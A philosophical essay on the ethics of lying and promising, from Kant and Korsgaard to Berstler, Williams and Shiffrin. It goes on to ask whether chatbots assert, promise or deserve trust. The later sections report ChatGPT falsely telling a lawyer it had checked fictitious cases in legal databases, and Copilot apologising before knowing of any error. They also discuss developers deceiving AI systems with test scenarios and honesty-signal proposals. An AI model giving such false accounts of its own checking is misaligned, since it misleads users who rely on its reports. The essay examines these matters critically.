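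On this reading, the borrower does wrong even if he damages nothing, since his method works only because most people don't use it. As Korsgaard puts it, "other people's honesty makes your deceit effective." Kant does rely on the causal version of the dependence claim, since he assumes that people would stop believing promises if false ones became universal. But he doesn't need to think that the borrower's promise makes that more likely.

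### Liars whom nobody can pick out

Even if false promises by people in need were universal, lenders might still believe promises. Suppose one borrower in twenty is hopelessly in debt, looks just like the others, and always promises falsely, while the other nineteen repay because they promised to. A lender who knows this can still be 95 per cent confident in a promise, and may well lend. The desperate borrower then gets the money even though everybody in that position makes the same false promise. Kant's prediction holds if lenders can recognise desperate borrowers, or if there are a great many of them. If they are few and well hidden, the practical reading seems to permit their false promises.

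A similar difficulty affects Kant's most notorious example. In an essay of 1797, he held that a householder must not lie to a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is inside. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argues that the Formula of Universal Law permits the lie if the murderer is hiding his purpose. Even if everyone lied to murderers they recognised, this murderer would still believe the answer, because he thinks the householder hasn't recognised him. The lie would work even if the householder had announced in advance that he lies to murderers.

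Korsgaard admits that this lie evades the test more than it passes it. The same reasoning covers lying to a philanthropist who pretends to be taking a survey so that he can find suitable people to give money to. Someone who has seen through him could lie to get some of the money, and the lie would work even if everyone who saw through him lied. Korsgaard accepts that her argument can't rule this out, but she sees no good reason to do it and thinks it would be better to tell him that one knows what he is doing.

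Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, replies that the murderer knows he is a murderer. If he also knows that everyone lies to murderers, he will conclude that the householder is about to lie. Korsgaard's argument therefore works only if the householder's maxim is to lie to people he *believes* are murderers, and Pruss thinks that maxims don't normally mention the agent's own beliefs. For example, a woman who wants to learn from the wise wants teachers who really are wise, and a friend could help her by correcting her mistakes about who is wise.

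Pruss seems right about what the householder wants. But his universal law has people lying even to murderers they haven't recognised, as if a law of nature made them. He accepts this, because Kant did speak of laws of nature. Still, it is hard to see why the wrongness of her lie should depend on what would happen in such a world, since no policy that people could follow would produce it.

Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, doubts that the murderer's disguise should matter. In traditional versions of the story, the murderer chases his victim openly, often with a drawn sword. The householder can't stay silent because the murderer threatens to kill him too. If people may lie to a murderer who conceals his plans, it would be strange if they had to be honest with one who announces them. Yet if everyone lied to murderers, the open murderer is the one who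 would learn not to believe them. This is a good reason to doubt that the universal-law test identifies what is wrong with lying. Whether a lie would still work if everyone told it depends on what the hearer knows, which often has little to do with whether the lie is wrong.

Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating people merely as means, gives a different explanation. According to Korsgaard, it rules out every lie, no matter how many other people lie. A lender can't agree to a false promise, because he doesn't know he is being offered one. If he knows the promise is false and hands over the money anyway, he is either making a gift or pretending to accept a promise. The borrower treats the lender's reason like a machine and works out "what levers to pull" to get the loan.

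Korsgaard takes this as an ideal for people who deal honestly with one another, and she thinks ethics needs special principles for dealing with evil. The murderer is trying to use the householder's honesty as a tool, so the householder may resist by lying, much as he may resist force with force. He also has reason to lie, because he should help his friend and not let anyone use his honesty for an evil purpose. This defence also seems to cover lying to the murderer with the drawn sword.

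### Does one more lie do any damage?

In the 1797 essay, Kant himself argued from damage. According to Timmermann, he claimed that lying, or a right to lie, threatens to make contracts impossible and so wrongs humanity in general. Timmermann calls this argument "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis. In the 1770s Kant thought that lying broke a tacit agreement to exchange information, which left room for some untrue statements. By the 1790s he regarded truthfulness chiefly as a duty speakers owe themselves.

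The argument from damage fits utilitarianism better. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick held that truth-telling is so obviously useful that its usefulness needs no proof. He noticed that people hesitate to insist on it where it stops being useful, as when a criminal could profit from the truth or bad news could harm an invalid. But he thought that even a lie to a criminal might do harm by weakening the liar's habit of honesty and setting a bad example. He considered the general habit of telling the truth so valuable that even strong reasons for a lie could not easily be shown to outweigh it.

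The practice of assertion survives a great many lies, which is a problem for the view that lying is wrong because it damages the practice. People in surveys admit to one or two lies a day on average, yet, as Berstler says, assertion "seems to be doing just fine." Suppose the people of a city make a million statements today and 50,000 of them are lies. If one more speaker lies instead of telling the truth, the share of lies rises from 5 per cent to 5.0001 per cent, which no hearer could notice.

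A utilitarian can answer that a small chance of serious damage still counts. Suppose visitors to a town will stop asking for directions once a certain number of lies have come to light, and will then waste 5,000 hours wandering about. Nobody knows the number, but it is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000. Each lie that comes to light then has a one in a thousand chance of being the one that makes visitors stop asking, so it wastes five hours on average. A stranger who sends someone to the canal for fun should count those five hours among the harms of her lie.

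This reply doesn't work for a lie that nobody discovers. A visitor who never learns that he was misled will trust the next stranger as much as before. Jonathan Webber suggests that a liar does damage by losing her own credibility, since other people can then no longer learn from her. But she loses it only if people find out that she lied. Berstler grants that the loss might matter among three people on a desert island. In a large community, others can usually supply any useful information the liar had, unless she is a rare expert or the only witness to something important.

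Sidgwick could still say that a secret lie weakens the liar's habit of honesty, so that she lies more carelessly later. That gives most people a reason to avoid secret lies, but it doesn't give one to a dying man. Sidgwick accepted that secrecy can make an act right that would otherwise be wrong. In a passage that Piper quotes, he added that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He thought that in a community of enlightened utilitarians, however, nobody could justify a lie while admitting that it would be harmful for others in the same position to tell one, because they would all reason in the same way.

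Piper points out that if a utilitarian's neighbours in ordinary society knew his principles, they could work out when he would make a secret exception, and the exception would no longer be secret. He would have to hide his convictions even from close friends, or do without close friends. This is a good objection to living by a policy of secret lies. It doesn't show that any particular lie does harm if it stays hidden, and a person who lies only once may never need such a policy.

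The argument from damage also shares a weakness with Rawls's account of promising, since it doesn't explain why the visitor at the canal has a special complaint against the stranger.

### Berstler's argument from fair play

A passenger without a ticket can take unfair advantage of a tram service without doing it any noticeable harm. Berstler argues that a liar does something similar to language, in roughly these steps:

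1. Words mean what they do because speakers follow a convention of truthfulness and hearers follow one of trust, as Lewis held.
2. Everyone who speaks the language benefits from these conventions. People maintain them at a small cost, by giving up lies and careless assertions.
3. By a principle of fairness like Rawls's, people who benefit from a just cooperative arrangement ought to follow its rules. For example, a lecturer who eats the snacks at her department's weekly tea should take her turn to bring some, although the tea would continue if she didn't.
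4. A liar uses the meanings that other people's truthfulness maintains, but doesn't do her share to maintain them. This is unfair to everyone who speaks the language.
5. A speaker who misleads without lying follows the convention of truthfulness, so she isn't unfair in this way.

The fourth step needs the broader version of Lewis's convention, which covers ordinary lies.

The fifth step explains why Judith might prefer to tell her brother Quentin that his cake is the best dessert she has had all week, rather than lie and call it delicious. She believes what her sentence means. Quentin hears a compliment, but no convention connects the sentence with one. If he had known that her only other dessert was a burned experiment, the same words could have been an insult. But "It's delicious" means what it does because people generally say it only when they believe it, and Judith would have broken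 that convention by saying it.

Philosophers influenced by Kant have often explained the difference between lying and misleading by saying that a person who is misled draws the false conclusion himself, and so is partly responsible for it. Berstler compares lying and misleading to passing someone two false messages, one written plainly and the other hidden in a word search. The second takes more effort to read, but the sender is just as responsible for the false belief it produces. Judith likewise meant Quentin to find the compliment.

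Berstler still thinks Judith did something wrong, since she deceived her brother. A lie would have been slightly worse, because it would have deceived him equally and been unfair as well. This extra reason against lying can be too slight to notice. In another of her examples, Frank is fatally allergic to peanuts, and Miranda, who wants to kill him, cooks with peanut oil and tells him truthfully, "There aren't any peanuts in it." She would hardly seem worse if she had lied and said that the dish was safe. Berstler answers that the lie would have been worse, but that the attempted murder makes the difference impossible to feel. She says much the same about white lies, where lying and misleading both seem so harmless that people may not notice which is better. This is plausible, but it makes her claim hard to test against people's judgements about very serious or very trivial cases.

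The account does explain why the bank robber's denial is wrong even though it deceives nobody. It also implies that the householder still owes something to other speakers, even if the murderer has lost any claim to the truth. The householder therefore has a small reason to mislead the murderer with a true remark instead of lying, if he can think of one in time, but saving his friend matters far more.

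Berstler also concludes that someone who decides to use "cat" for dogs as well as cats acts unfairly, because he too departs from the convention. She says the same of people who introduce scientific jargon, though she thinks its benefits can outweigh the unfairness. But a scientist who defines a new term and then uses it honestly hardly seems to be taking advantage of anybody. If the scientist and the liar are unfair for the same reason, unfairness can't be the whole explanation of what is wrong with insincerity.

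### What about people who never chose to join?

A duty of fair play seems to arise only when people voluntarily accept the benefits of an arrangement. Robert Nozick pointed out that receiving a gift doesn't oblige anyone to give something back. A first language is rather like a gift, since children learn it long before they could agree to any terms, and adults can't easily do without it.

Berstler replies that some philosophers think fair play can bind people who can't avoid a public good, such as clean air or national security. But she also thinks people can opt out of language by no longer saying anything or believing anything they are told. A hermit who did this would still benefit from what he had learned earlier. Berstler compares him with someone who hears a concert from her house near the park. The neighbours who paid for the band can't charge her for that, though they could if she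 walked over to listen.

Opting out is hardly a real choice when it means giving up so much. Hume made a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He said we might as well claim that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea.

A better reply may be that a liar chooses to use the practice when he lies. Someone born in a town with trams didn't choose to have them there, but he still chooses to board one without paying. A seller who calls a bad lamp sound chooses to use the meaning of "sound", and he profits from other sellers' honesty. This argument doesn't require him to have agreed to anything as a child. It also implies that fairness binds people less when they must speak under threat. The householder who has to answer yes or no with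 a sword at his throat didn't choose to take part in that conversation.

### Williams on valuing sincerity for itself

The arguments from damage and from fairness both start with a practice that people already trust. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams asked what people must be like to have such a practice. He used a genealogy, an imaginary history meant to show why people need something. He imagined a small group who share a language and depend on one another for information, because each is sometimes where the others are not. Somebody up a tree, for example, can see a danger that those on the ground can't. The group therefore needs its members to have two virtues, which Williams called Accuracy and Sincerity.

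A hunter who has found game might do better to keep quiet about it or send the other hunters the wrong way. If he values sincerity only for its benefits, he has no reason to be sincere when a lie would benefit him more. The others can work this out, so they can't rely on him when they most need to. Williams concluded that people get the benefits of trust only if enough of them value sincerity for its own sake. He added that they can't do this simply because it would be useful, and that they have to be able to make sense of sincerity by connecting it with other things they care about, such as friendship or self-respect.

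The argument from damage objects to lying because lies weaken trust. On this view, though, there would be much less trust to weaken if people had no other objection to lying. The die-rolling experiments fit Williams's view fairly well, though a wish to look honest explained some of people's restraint. Williams may have underestimated reputation, which can keep a stallholder truthful even if he cares only about his profits. But reputation can't deter lies that nobody will discover, which were also the hardest cases for Sidgwick.

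A sceptic could say that Williams has shown only that it is useful for people to think sincerity valuable in itself, and that a useful belief may still be false. Williams thought that if people more or less have to treat something as good in itself, and can make sense of doing so, then it is good in itself and no further proof is needed. This will not satisfy someone who wants a reason to be sincere that doesn't depend on human needs, but it is hard to say what such a reason would be.

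Williams would not have thought better of Judith for misleading Quentin with a true sentence. Berstler lists him among the philosophers who think people are mistaken to find lying worse than misleading. If what matters is whether Quentin can trust his sister, she let him down just as she would have by lying.

### Shiffrin on access to other minds

In *Speech Matters* (2014), Shiffrin separates what is wrong with lying from what is wrong with deceiving. People can't see into one another's minds. They can learn something from faces and behaviour, but a frown doesn't reveal exactly what someone believes, or why. They depend on that person to tell them sincerely. Shiffrin thinks people need this access to understand one another, to cooperate, and to treat one another properly. A liar presents a statement as a reliable guide to what she believes when it isn't, and so corrupts the only direct access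 that others have to her mind. This is wrong even if her hearers aren't deceived.

Berstler cites Shiffrin for the view that even one lie degrades the practice of assertion and harms everybody's ability to assert. Berstler finds this implausible because assertion survives so many lies. Her criticism is fair if Shiffrin's view requires measurable harm to the whole practice. But Shiffrin's point about access also applies to two people. If Judith lies to Quentin by saying that the cake is delicious, he loses his best way of finding out what she thinks of it, even if nobody else's conversations are affected. He therefore has a complaint of his own, which neither the argument from damage nor the argument from fairness gave him.

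Shiffrin permits telling the murderer something false. She argues that in some situations a hearer has no good claim to take what a speaker says as a guide to the speaker's beliefs, and that a person who wants the information in order to kill someone is one such hearer.

Her view also suggests a reason to distinguish Judith's remark from a lie without appealing to fairness. Judith deceives Quentin, but he can still ask, "Yes, but do you actually like it?" If she is unwilling to lie, she will have to answer truthfully, refuse to answer, or find another evasion. If she evades again, he will probably guess the truth.

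## Can an AI system take part in asserting and promising?

Quentin can ask his sister what she really thinks of his cake because she has an opinion to share or hide. A visitor who asks a chatbot the way to the station may get the same answer a stranger would give, "Left at the church." If the directions are wrong, he can complain that they were wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone asserted them. They also disagree about whether anyone has promised him anything if the chatbot adds that it will be more careful next time.

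### Two stages of training

Developers train the language model behind a modern chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict how text continues. It can then continue almost any text plausibly, whether a timetable or a ghost story, and may well continue a question with more questions. In the second, fine-tuning, developers train it to give answers. They show it good examples, and then strengthen the tendencies that lead to answers that people prefer or that pass a test, such as running a program to see whether it works. Pretraining therefore favours likely text, and fine-tuning favours text that people prefer or that passes tests, which is not quite the same as favouring true text in either case.

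### Can anyone hold a chatbot to its answers?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those it deals with can sanction it. They think that a model with no fine-tuning fails the first requirement. A model fine-tuned for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to what its sources support), may meet the first requirement but still fails the second.

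Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, say that the second requirement is met only if hearers keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can notice how often a chatbot is right, and fine-tuning may make it sensitive to people's judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn deny that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but the presses don't punish it. They suggest that losing credibility would probably be bad for a machine only if it were conscious or cared about something, and they see little reason to think that any current chatbot is conscious or cares about anything.

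This condition makes no difference to a hearer who only wants to know how likely an answer is to be true. A stallholder stays honest because lying would lose him customers, but a machine's users would be just as safe if complaints corrected it as reliably. The condition matters more to the normative expectation, since it makes no sense to resent a thermometer. But a speaker can lie without caring about his credibility, as a dying man can when he no longer minds what anyone thinks of him. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that the dying man, unlike the thermometer, at least has interests that other people can damage.

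Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, reaches a similar conclusion from accounts of assertion as commitment, like Brandom's. He argues that if breaking a commitment can't have consequences for the speaker, there was no commitment. A person has one life and reasons to look after it, whereas a chatbot can be copied, backed up and restored by its owner. It is also unclear whether the speaker would be the model or the copy running in a single conversation. Schlangen concludes that chatbots produce only "loose talk", meaning sentences that may lead a hearer to believe something but don't entitle him to, because no speaker has to answer for them. This is different from harmless imprecision, like Marie's remark that she lives in Paris. If the visitor passes a chatbot's directions on to his wife and she asks how he knows, he can't refer her to anyone who will defend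 them.

Schlangen doubts that naming sources would help chatbots, since a claim about where information came from can be as unreliable as the information itself. This seems too pessimistic when users can open and read the source, because they can then hold its author to account. Users may also abandon a model that gives bad answers, or its developers may retrain it, which Schlangen calls "some semblance of accountability, but only in aggregate".

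### Is asserting all or nothing?

Some critics think chatbots lack something more basic than the capacity to suffer sanctions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a sentence has literal meaning only if it is produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes chatbots as playing characters "all the way down", with no true voice behind the character. On that view, a chatbot can neither assert a falsehood in good faith nor deliberately deceive anyone. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that speakers implicitly claim that what they say is true, appropriate and sincere. Monti argues that a chatbot can't make these claims because it lacks the experience of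 the world, social relationships and inner life that would support them.

A speaker's lack of beliefs and intentions may not matter much to a hearer who only wants information. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses an airport announcement, which tells travellers the same thing whether an employee or a computer produces it. The paper still denies that language models assert, but its reason is that they aren't cooperative partners in a conversation to whom people owe mutual respect.

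Williams and Bayne think the objections have force, but they also see a serious case for the view that chatbots can make assertions. Giving information is arguably part of what chatbots are for, and people keep using them partly because they do it well enough. Chatbots also seem to switch between speech acts. A false sentence is a fault when it answers a factual question but not when it appears in a story the user asked for, which suggests that only the answer presents something as fact. Chatbots can also often defend an answer, explain it, or take it back when someone shows that it is wrong.

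There is also some evidence that chatbots have states resembling beliefs. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two Llama models that tracked whether a sentence was true. Altering these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and vice versa. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have criticised the methods of other such studies, but they still regard it as an open question whether language models have anything like beliefs. When Williams and Bayne wrote, there was weaker evidence that chatbots can reason about what their hearers believe.

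Williams and Bayne propose calling chatbots "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "Zoo!" when her parents ask what she did today may understand only part of what she says and has no reputation to protect, but she seems to be doing something close to asserting. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that speech acts come in degrees, since promising and betting look like things a person either does or doesn't do. Williams and Bayne answer that children seem to acquire the abilities needed for assertion gradually.

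They are probably right about the abilities. But adults can make allowances for a toddler partly because little depends on what she says. A visitor may depend on a chatbot's answer to catch his train, and knowing that the answer was a proto-assertion doesn't help him decide how far to rely on it or whom to blame if he misses the train.

### Who is responsible for the directions?

One answer is that chatbots speak for other people. In Philip Nickel's example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. On this view, a company might similarly be the real speaker of its chatbot's answers. Williams and Bayne object that usually nobody is in the father's position, because no person composed or approved what the chatbot said when it gave directions to the station, for example. The idea fits better where an organisation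 has endorsed the outputs in advance, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines.

Butlin and Viebahn find a problem even in such cases. A person who reads out someone else's script only passes on that person's assertions, which hardly describes a chatbot that composes its own answers. But a press officer who decides how to express her employer's view makes her own assertions about what the employer thinks. If a chatbot is like a press officer, we still need to know whether it can assert anything.

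Fintan Mallory suggests that users engage in make-believe, treating the chatbot as a fictional character who tells them things. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, explain how such pretence can be useful. Someone who tells a friend to look up from Orion's belt uses a story about a hunter to point at real stars. Similarly, a visitor can learn something about a real town by pretending that a chatbot is telling him the way. He needn't be aware of pretending, as long as he could recognise the fiction if someone challenged him. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, although a chatbot seems much closer to being a speaker. The make-believe also leaves the visitor with no one to complain to, since a fictional character can't owe him anything.

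In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that this gap differs from the one people worry about when a self-driving car causes an accident. Assertions and promises create commitments to particular people, so the visitor lacks someone who is answerable to him. Löhr thinks that treating the chatbot as someone's proxy doesn't close the gap, and that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility. A court could still make a company pay for the visitor's missed train, but that wouldn't show that the company had told him anything.

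Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, argues that machine outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people feel that chatbots assert in one sense and not in another. For example, a fine-tuned chatbot does fairly well if asserting means producing sentences that aim at truth, but much worse if it means offering one's word and taking responsibility for it, as on Moran's account. This seems a sensible way to treat the disagreement, but it doesn't remove Löhr's problem, because the conceptions that chatbots satisfy best specify the least about what a speaker owes her hearer.

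### Does later training answer the charge of bullshit?

In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to avoid it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits him without caring whether it is true. Magnus and colleagues note that the charge fits well with the view that chatbots can't really assert anything, and explains why their false answers aren't lies.

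The charge is most convincing against a model that has had only pretraining. Such a model learns that a sentence about Chad is likely to name N'Djamena as the capital, and it learns popular myths in the same way. But its outputs still have some connection to the facts, because many of the people who wrote the training text were trying to get things right. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes this connection as inherited. It weakens when the model needs information that the text doesn't contain. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" may come from a laboratory instrument that technicians check regularly, or from a model that has learned what laboratory reports look like. The sentence means the same in both cases, but only the instrument's reading would have been different if the sample had contained less lead.

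Fine-tuning can strengthen the connection, depending on what the developers reward. Reynolds predicts that training on people's preferences will make answers better suited to the conversation before it makes them more responsive to the facts. This is plausible because a rater who doesn't know where the station is can still tell that an answer is clear and friendly. Rewards for solving problems with checkable answers should do more to strengthen the connection, as should tools that a chatbot uses while answering. For instance, a model can discover and correct mistakes in a program it has written by running it.

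Reynolds reports a more sceptical conclusion from Ruyant (2026), that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions and not the world. If so, fine-tuning may teach a model only which answers are acceptable. If developers accept only correct answers, this limitation hardly matters to a user who asks the kind of question they checked, but it does matter when he asks a different kind and gets an answer in the same confident style.

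Later training therefore weakens the charge, more on some subjects than on others, but only as a complaint about reliability. Frankfurt was also criticising the attitude of people who ought to care about the truth and don't. If a chatbot can't care about anything, it is indifferent to the truth only in the way a dictionary is, and the criticism may apply better to a company that sells confident answers without checking them.

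### What language models make of Moore's paradox

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) uses absurd-sounding sentences like Moore's "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" to test whether language models understand what asserting requires of a speaker. The 12 models tested were Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families. Each model answered both with and without writing out its reasoning first.

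In the first experiment, a woman called Robin sincerely makes a statement, and the model judges whether it makes sense. Zheng and colleagues used 200 different facts, such as that a side gate is closed, to compare Moore's kind of sentence with an ordinary one ("…but that's okay") and a contradiction ("…but it isn't"). Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, then Moore's sentences, then the contradictions, which is also how people rank them. Rewording the sentences didn't generally make the models accept them more often.

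The models' answers also depended on what Robin was doing. In another version, a teacher asks her to read a line from her worksheet and add a comment. "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" then makes sense, because she is reading the first half rather than asserting it. This setting raised acceptance of the sentence by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they didn't. It had much less effect on ordinary sentences and on a version of Moore's sentence whose first half wasn't on the worksheet.

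Zheng and colleagues then described 12 situations for Robin and asked the models how likely she was to say each of four things. They compared the ratings with what she would say if she followed various norms of assertion. Most models' ratings best fitted the norm of asserting only what one believes. In one situation, for example, Robin has seen inspection results showing that a glass skywalk is safe but still doesn't believe it. Nearly all the models treated "The skywalk is not safe" as something she might say, though her evidence was against it. With reasoning, the K2 models' ratings fitted a norm of justification as well as they fitted the belief norm.

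Finally, the models had to infer Robin's situation from Moore's sentence. If they were reasoning about her as a speaker, they should have chosen only situations where they had expected her to say it. They often chose others as well. When they reasoned before answering, they accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

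The mismatch is good evidence that the models don't work out their verdicts in the way the theory describes. The written reasoning is weaker evidence because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, it may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The ratings also don't quite show that the models accept a belief norm, because the question was how *likely* Robin was to say something. A woman who thinks a skywalk is dangerous will probably say so, whether or not she should, and a model could predict this without approving of it. When Kneer asked people what they approved of, very few accepted an airport gate number that Carlos had given on a hunch, even though he believed it.

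The experiments also provide little evidence about the models as speakers, because Robin is the speaker. A model might judge her statements perfectly and still output sentences that conflict with its own belief-like states, if it has any. To find out whether a model does this, researchers would have to compare its answers with those states, or with its answers in other circumstances. They would also have to decide what counts as a lie. When Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested ways of making models more honest, it noted that its definition of a lie differed from the everyday notion, which typically involves an intention to deceive.

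### "I'll be more careful next time"

Chatbots apologise often, and a serious apology contains something like a promise. Magnus and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest apologies, one of which is a commitment not to repeat the wrong. They began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry to hear that, asked what the topic had been, and said it wanted to help make things right. It apologised before it had any information about whether there was a mistake to apologise for.

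Magnus and colleagues doubt that a chatbot can commit itself to doing better. Many chatbots keep nothing from a conversation once the user closes it. More advanced versions can use earlier conversations, but users may not have this feature or may not know whether they do. They also argue that even if a chatbot performs better after apologising, the improvement doesn't show that the apology expressed a change of heart.

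The difficulty is smaller within a single conversation. If a chatbot says it will give all distances in kilometres from now on, that sentence stays in the text from which it produces its next answers, so it may well use kilometres in them. If it has a memory feature that works, it may still use them next week. The user then has good grounds for a predictive expectation. A friend who has forgotten a promise can usually recognise it as hers when reminded, but a chatbot with the memory feature off would, in a later conversation, have only the user's word for it, and might apologise just as readily for breaking a promise the user had invented.

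Hume's farmer keeps his word because otherwise nobody will trust him again. If users stop trusting a chatbot, the company loses money, but the company didn't choose the words of the chatbot's promise and may never learn of it. But a company knows whether it has built a product that tells people it will improve. If it hasn't given the product any way to improve, it is knowingly leading users to expect something false. On Scanlon's view, that would be wrong even if neither the company nor the chatbot had promised anything.

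Magnus and colleagues consider designing chatbots that don't use "I" at all, so that they wouldn't produce anything resembling an apology. But they also suggest that a chatbot's apologies could give users useful information, even without expressing remorse, if it apologised more strongly for worse mistakes, refused to apologise when it had been right, and reliably indicated when it would avoid an error in future.

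### Why should an AI system believe a promise?

Developers have also promised AI systems something in return for cooperation. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden argues that such offers are hard to believe while developers routinely put AI systems through false test scenarios. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people often lie to AI systems to find out how they would behave, and that developers largely control what the systems see and believe. A system might therefore suspect that an offer is a test, or that someone has manipulated its judgement.

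The lamp buyer's calculation applies here too. Suppose a company makes the same offer 100 times, 95 times as a test and 5 times for real. A system that can't tell the tests from the real offers should be only 5 per cent confident that any one offer is real. If it decides by expected value, it should accept only when the reward is worth more than twenty times what it gives up.

Finnveden proposes that companies reserve a string of characters for honest messages. They would announce the string so that models could learn about it in pretraining, and remove it from ordinary requests unless somebody had verified that the message was honest. They would also promise never to deceive a system about which string was the real one. If 99 in 100 messages containing the string were honest, a system that knew this could be 99 per cent confident in an offer that contained it.

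Davidson argued that no sign could guarantee sincerity, because liars would start using it at once. Finnveden's string avoids part of this problem because the company can stop outsiders from using it, but the company itself could still lie when using it. Forethought accepts that an honesty policy works only if the model believes the company has really adopted it. A model that learned about the policy from text the company selected might reasonably wonder whether the policy, too, was part of a test.

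Another difficulty is that false scenarios are useful. For example, it is hardly practical to test whether a system would steal money by letting it steal real money. Finnveden thinks that companies could keep most of the benefit without strictly deceiving their systems, by telling them that some of what they have seen on certain topics is false without saying which parts. Poker is a little like this, since everyone knows that some bets are bluffs. This would be more honest, but it would not make any particular offer on those topics easier to believe, so companies would still need the string or something like it.

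Finnveden also suggests that companies compensate AI systems that are harmed by helping the companies, especially if deception prevented a system from weighing that harm properly. This would give systems reason to act roughly as if people were being honest with them, but only if they first believed the promise of compensation. A company can also easily promise a reward in the distant future that other people may have to pay for.

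There may be moral reasons to keep such promises. *Being honest with AIs* raises the possibility that the interests of AI systems will at some point matter morally, in which case some ways of deceiving them would be wrong. It would be particularly bad to beg a system to trust in people's good intentions and then immediately betray it. Finnveden adds that moral reasons for keeping a promise can make it more credible. Williams made a similar point about the hunters, who could rely on one another only if enough of them valued sincerity for its own sake.

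An offer of a reward can influence what an AI system does even if all the system has is some internal estimate of how likely the reward is. Its developers' record of keeping promises therefore matters even if, as critics who deny that chatbots have beliefs might say, there is nobody to promise anything to. Hume's penalty for breaking a promise, never being trusted again, could apply to developers too. A company may be able to hide a broken promise from the model it was made to, but if people write about it, the next model may learn of it in pretraining.

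## Does an AI system's usefulness depend on its users' trust?

A chatbot doesn't obviously become useless if nobody believes its answers, whereas Hume's farmer loses his neighbour's help if nobody believes his promises. A programmer who thinks the chatbot is wrong half the time can still run the code it produces and keep whatever works. But a tenant who asks whether her landlord may evict her can't test the answer that way. She gains very little by asking unless she is willing to rely on the answer or pay someone to check it.

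### A thermometer or an informant?

On the instrument model, a chatbot is a device like a thermometer, and its users need only evidence that it is reliable. On the testimony model, users take its word much as they would take a stranger's, which requires something like trust in a speaker. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises an earlier version of this contrast, which the philosopher Billy Wheeler drew for robots. A person needs reasons to think a watch works before relying on it for the time, whereas people generally just trust what others tell them. A visitor may follow a stranger's directions unless something seems wrong, but on the instrument model he shouldn't follow a chatbot's until he has reason to think they are usually right.

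Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, defends the instrument model well. He holds that a trustworthy informant must at least present what she believes to be true. He thinks a chatbot can't do this because it doesn't understand its own sentences, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue, much as Schlangen did, that nobody can hold a machine accountable for its outputs. Reynolds adds that a model doesn't inherit the standing of the speakers whose text it learned from. He predicts that training will preserve general patterns in what people say better than who said it or what counts against it.

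Treating an AI system as an instrument also directs users to the right evidence. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, recounts a 2023 case in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court decisions it had cited were real. It replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access. The decisions did not exist, and a judge fined two lawyers for citing them. The lawyer had questioned ChatGPT as he might have questioned a colleague, when he should have looked up the cases.

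The testimony model fits how people behave. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that ordinary users argue with chatbots, get frustrated when they evade a question, and cite them in discussions. Developers encourage this by building systems that use "I", apologise and take back mistakes. The paper allows that researchers and programmers may consistently treat a chatbot's output as data to verify. People do treat chatbots as informants, but this doesn't show that they should. An abstract for a talk to the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023) calls the output of chatbots and talking satnavs "fake testimony", because it imitates an act of communication to achieve the effect its makers intend.

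A better argument for the testimony model is that users want more from a chatbot than from a thermometer. Because a chatbot answers questions about almost anything, instead of giving one kind of reading, its users also need it to indicate where its competence ends. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) say that a system should be competent in the relevant field, set out its grounds so that people can show where it is wrong, and behave as an honest and intellectually humble person would. They say that such behaviour serves the same purpose whatever the system's inner states are. Their account therefore applies the standards of testimony without requiring the system to believe anything.

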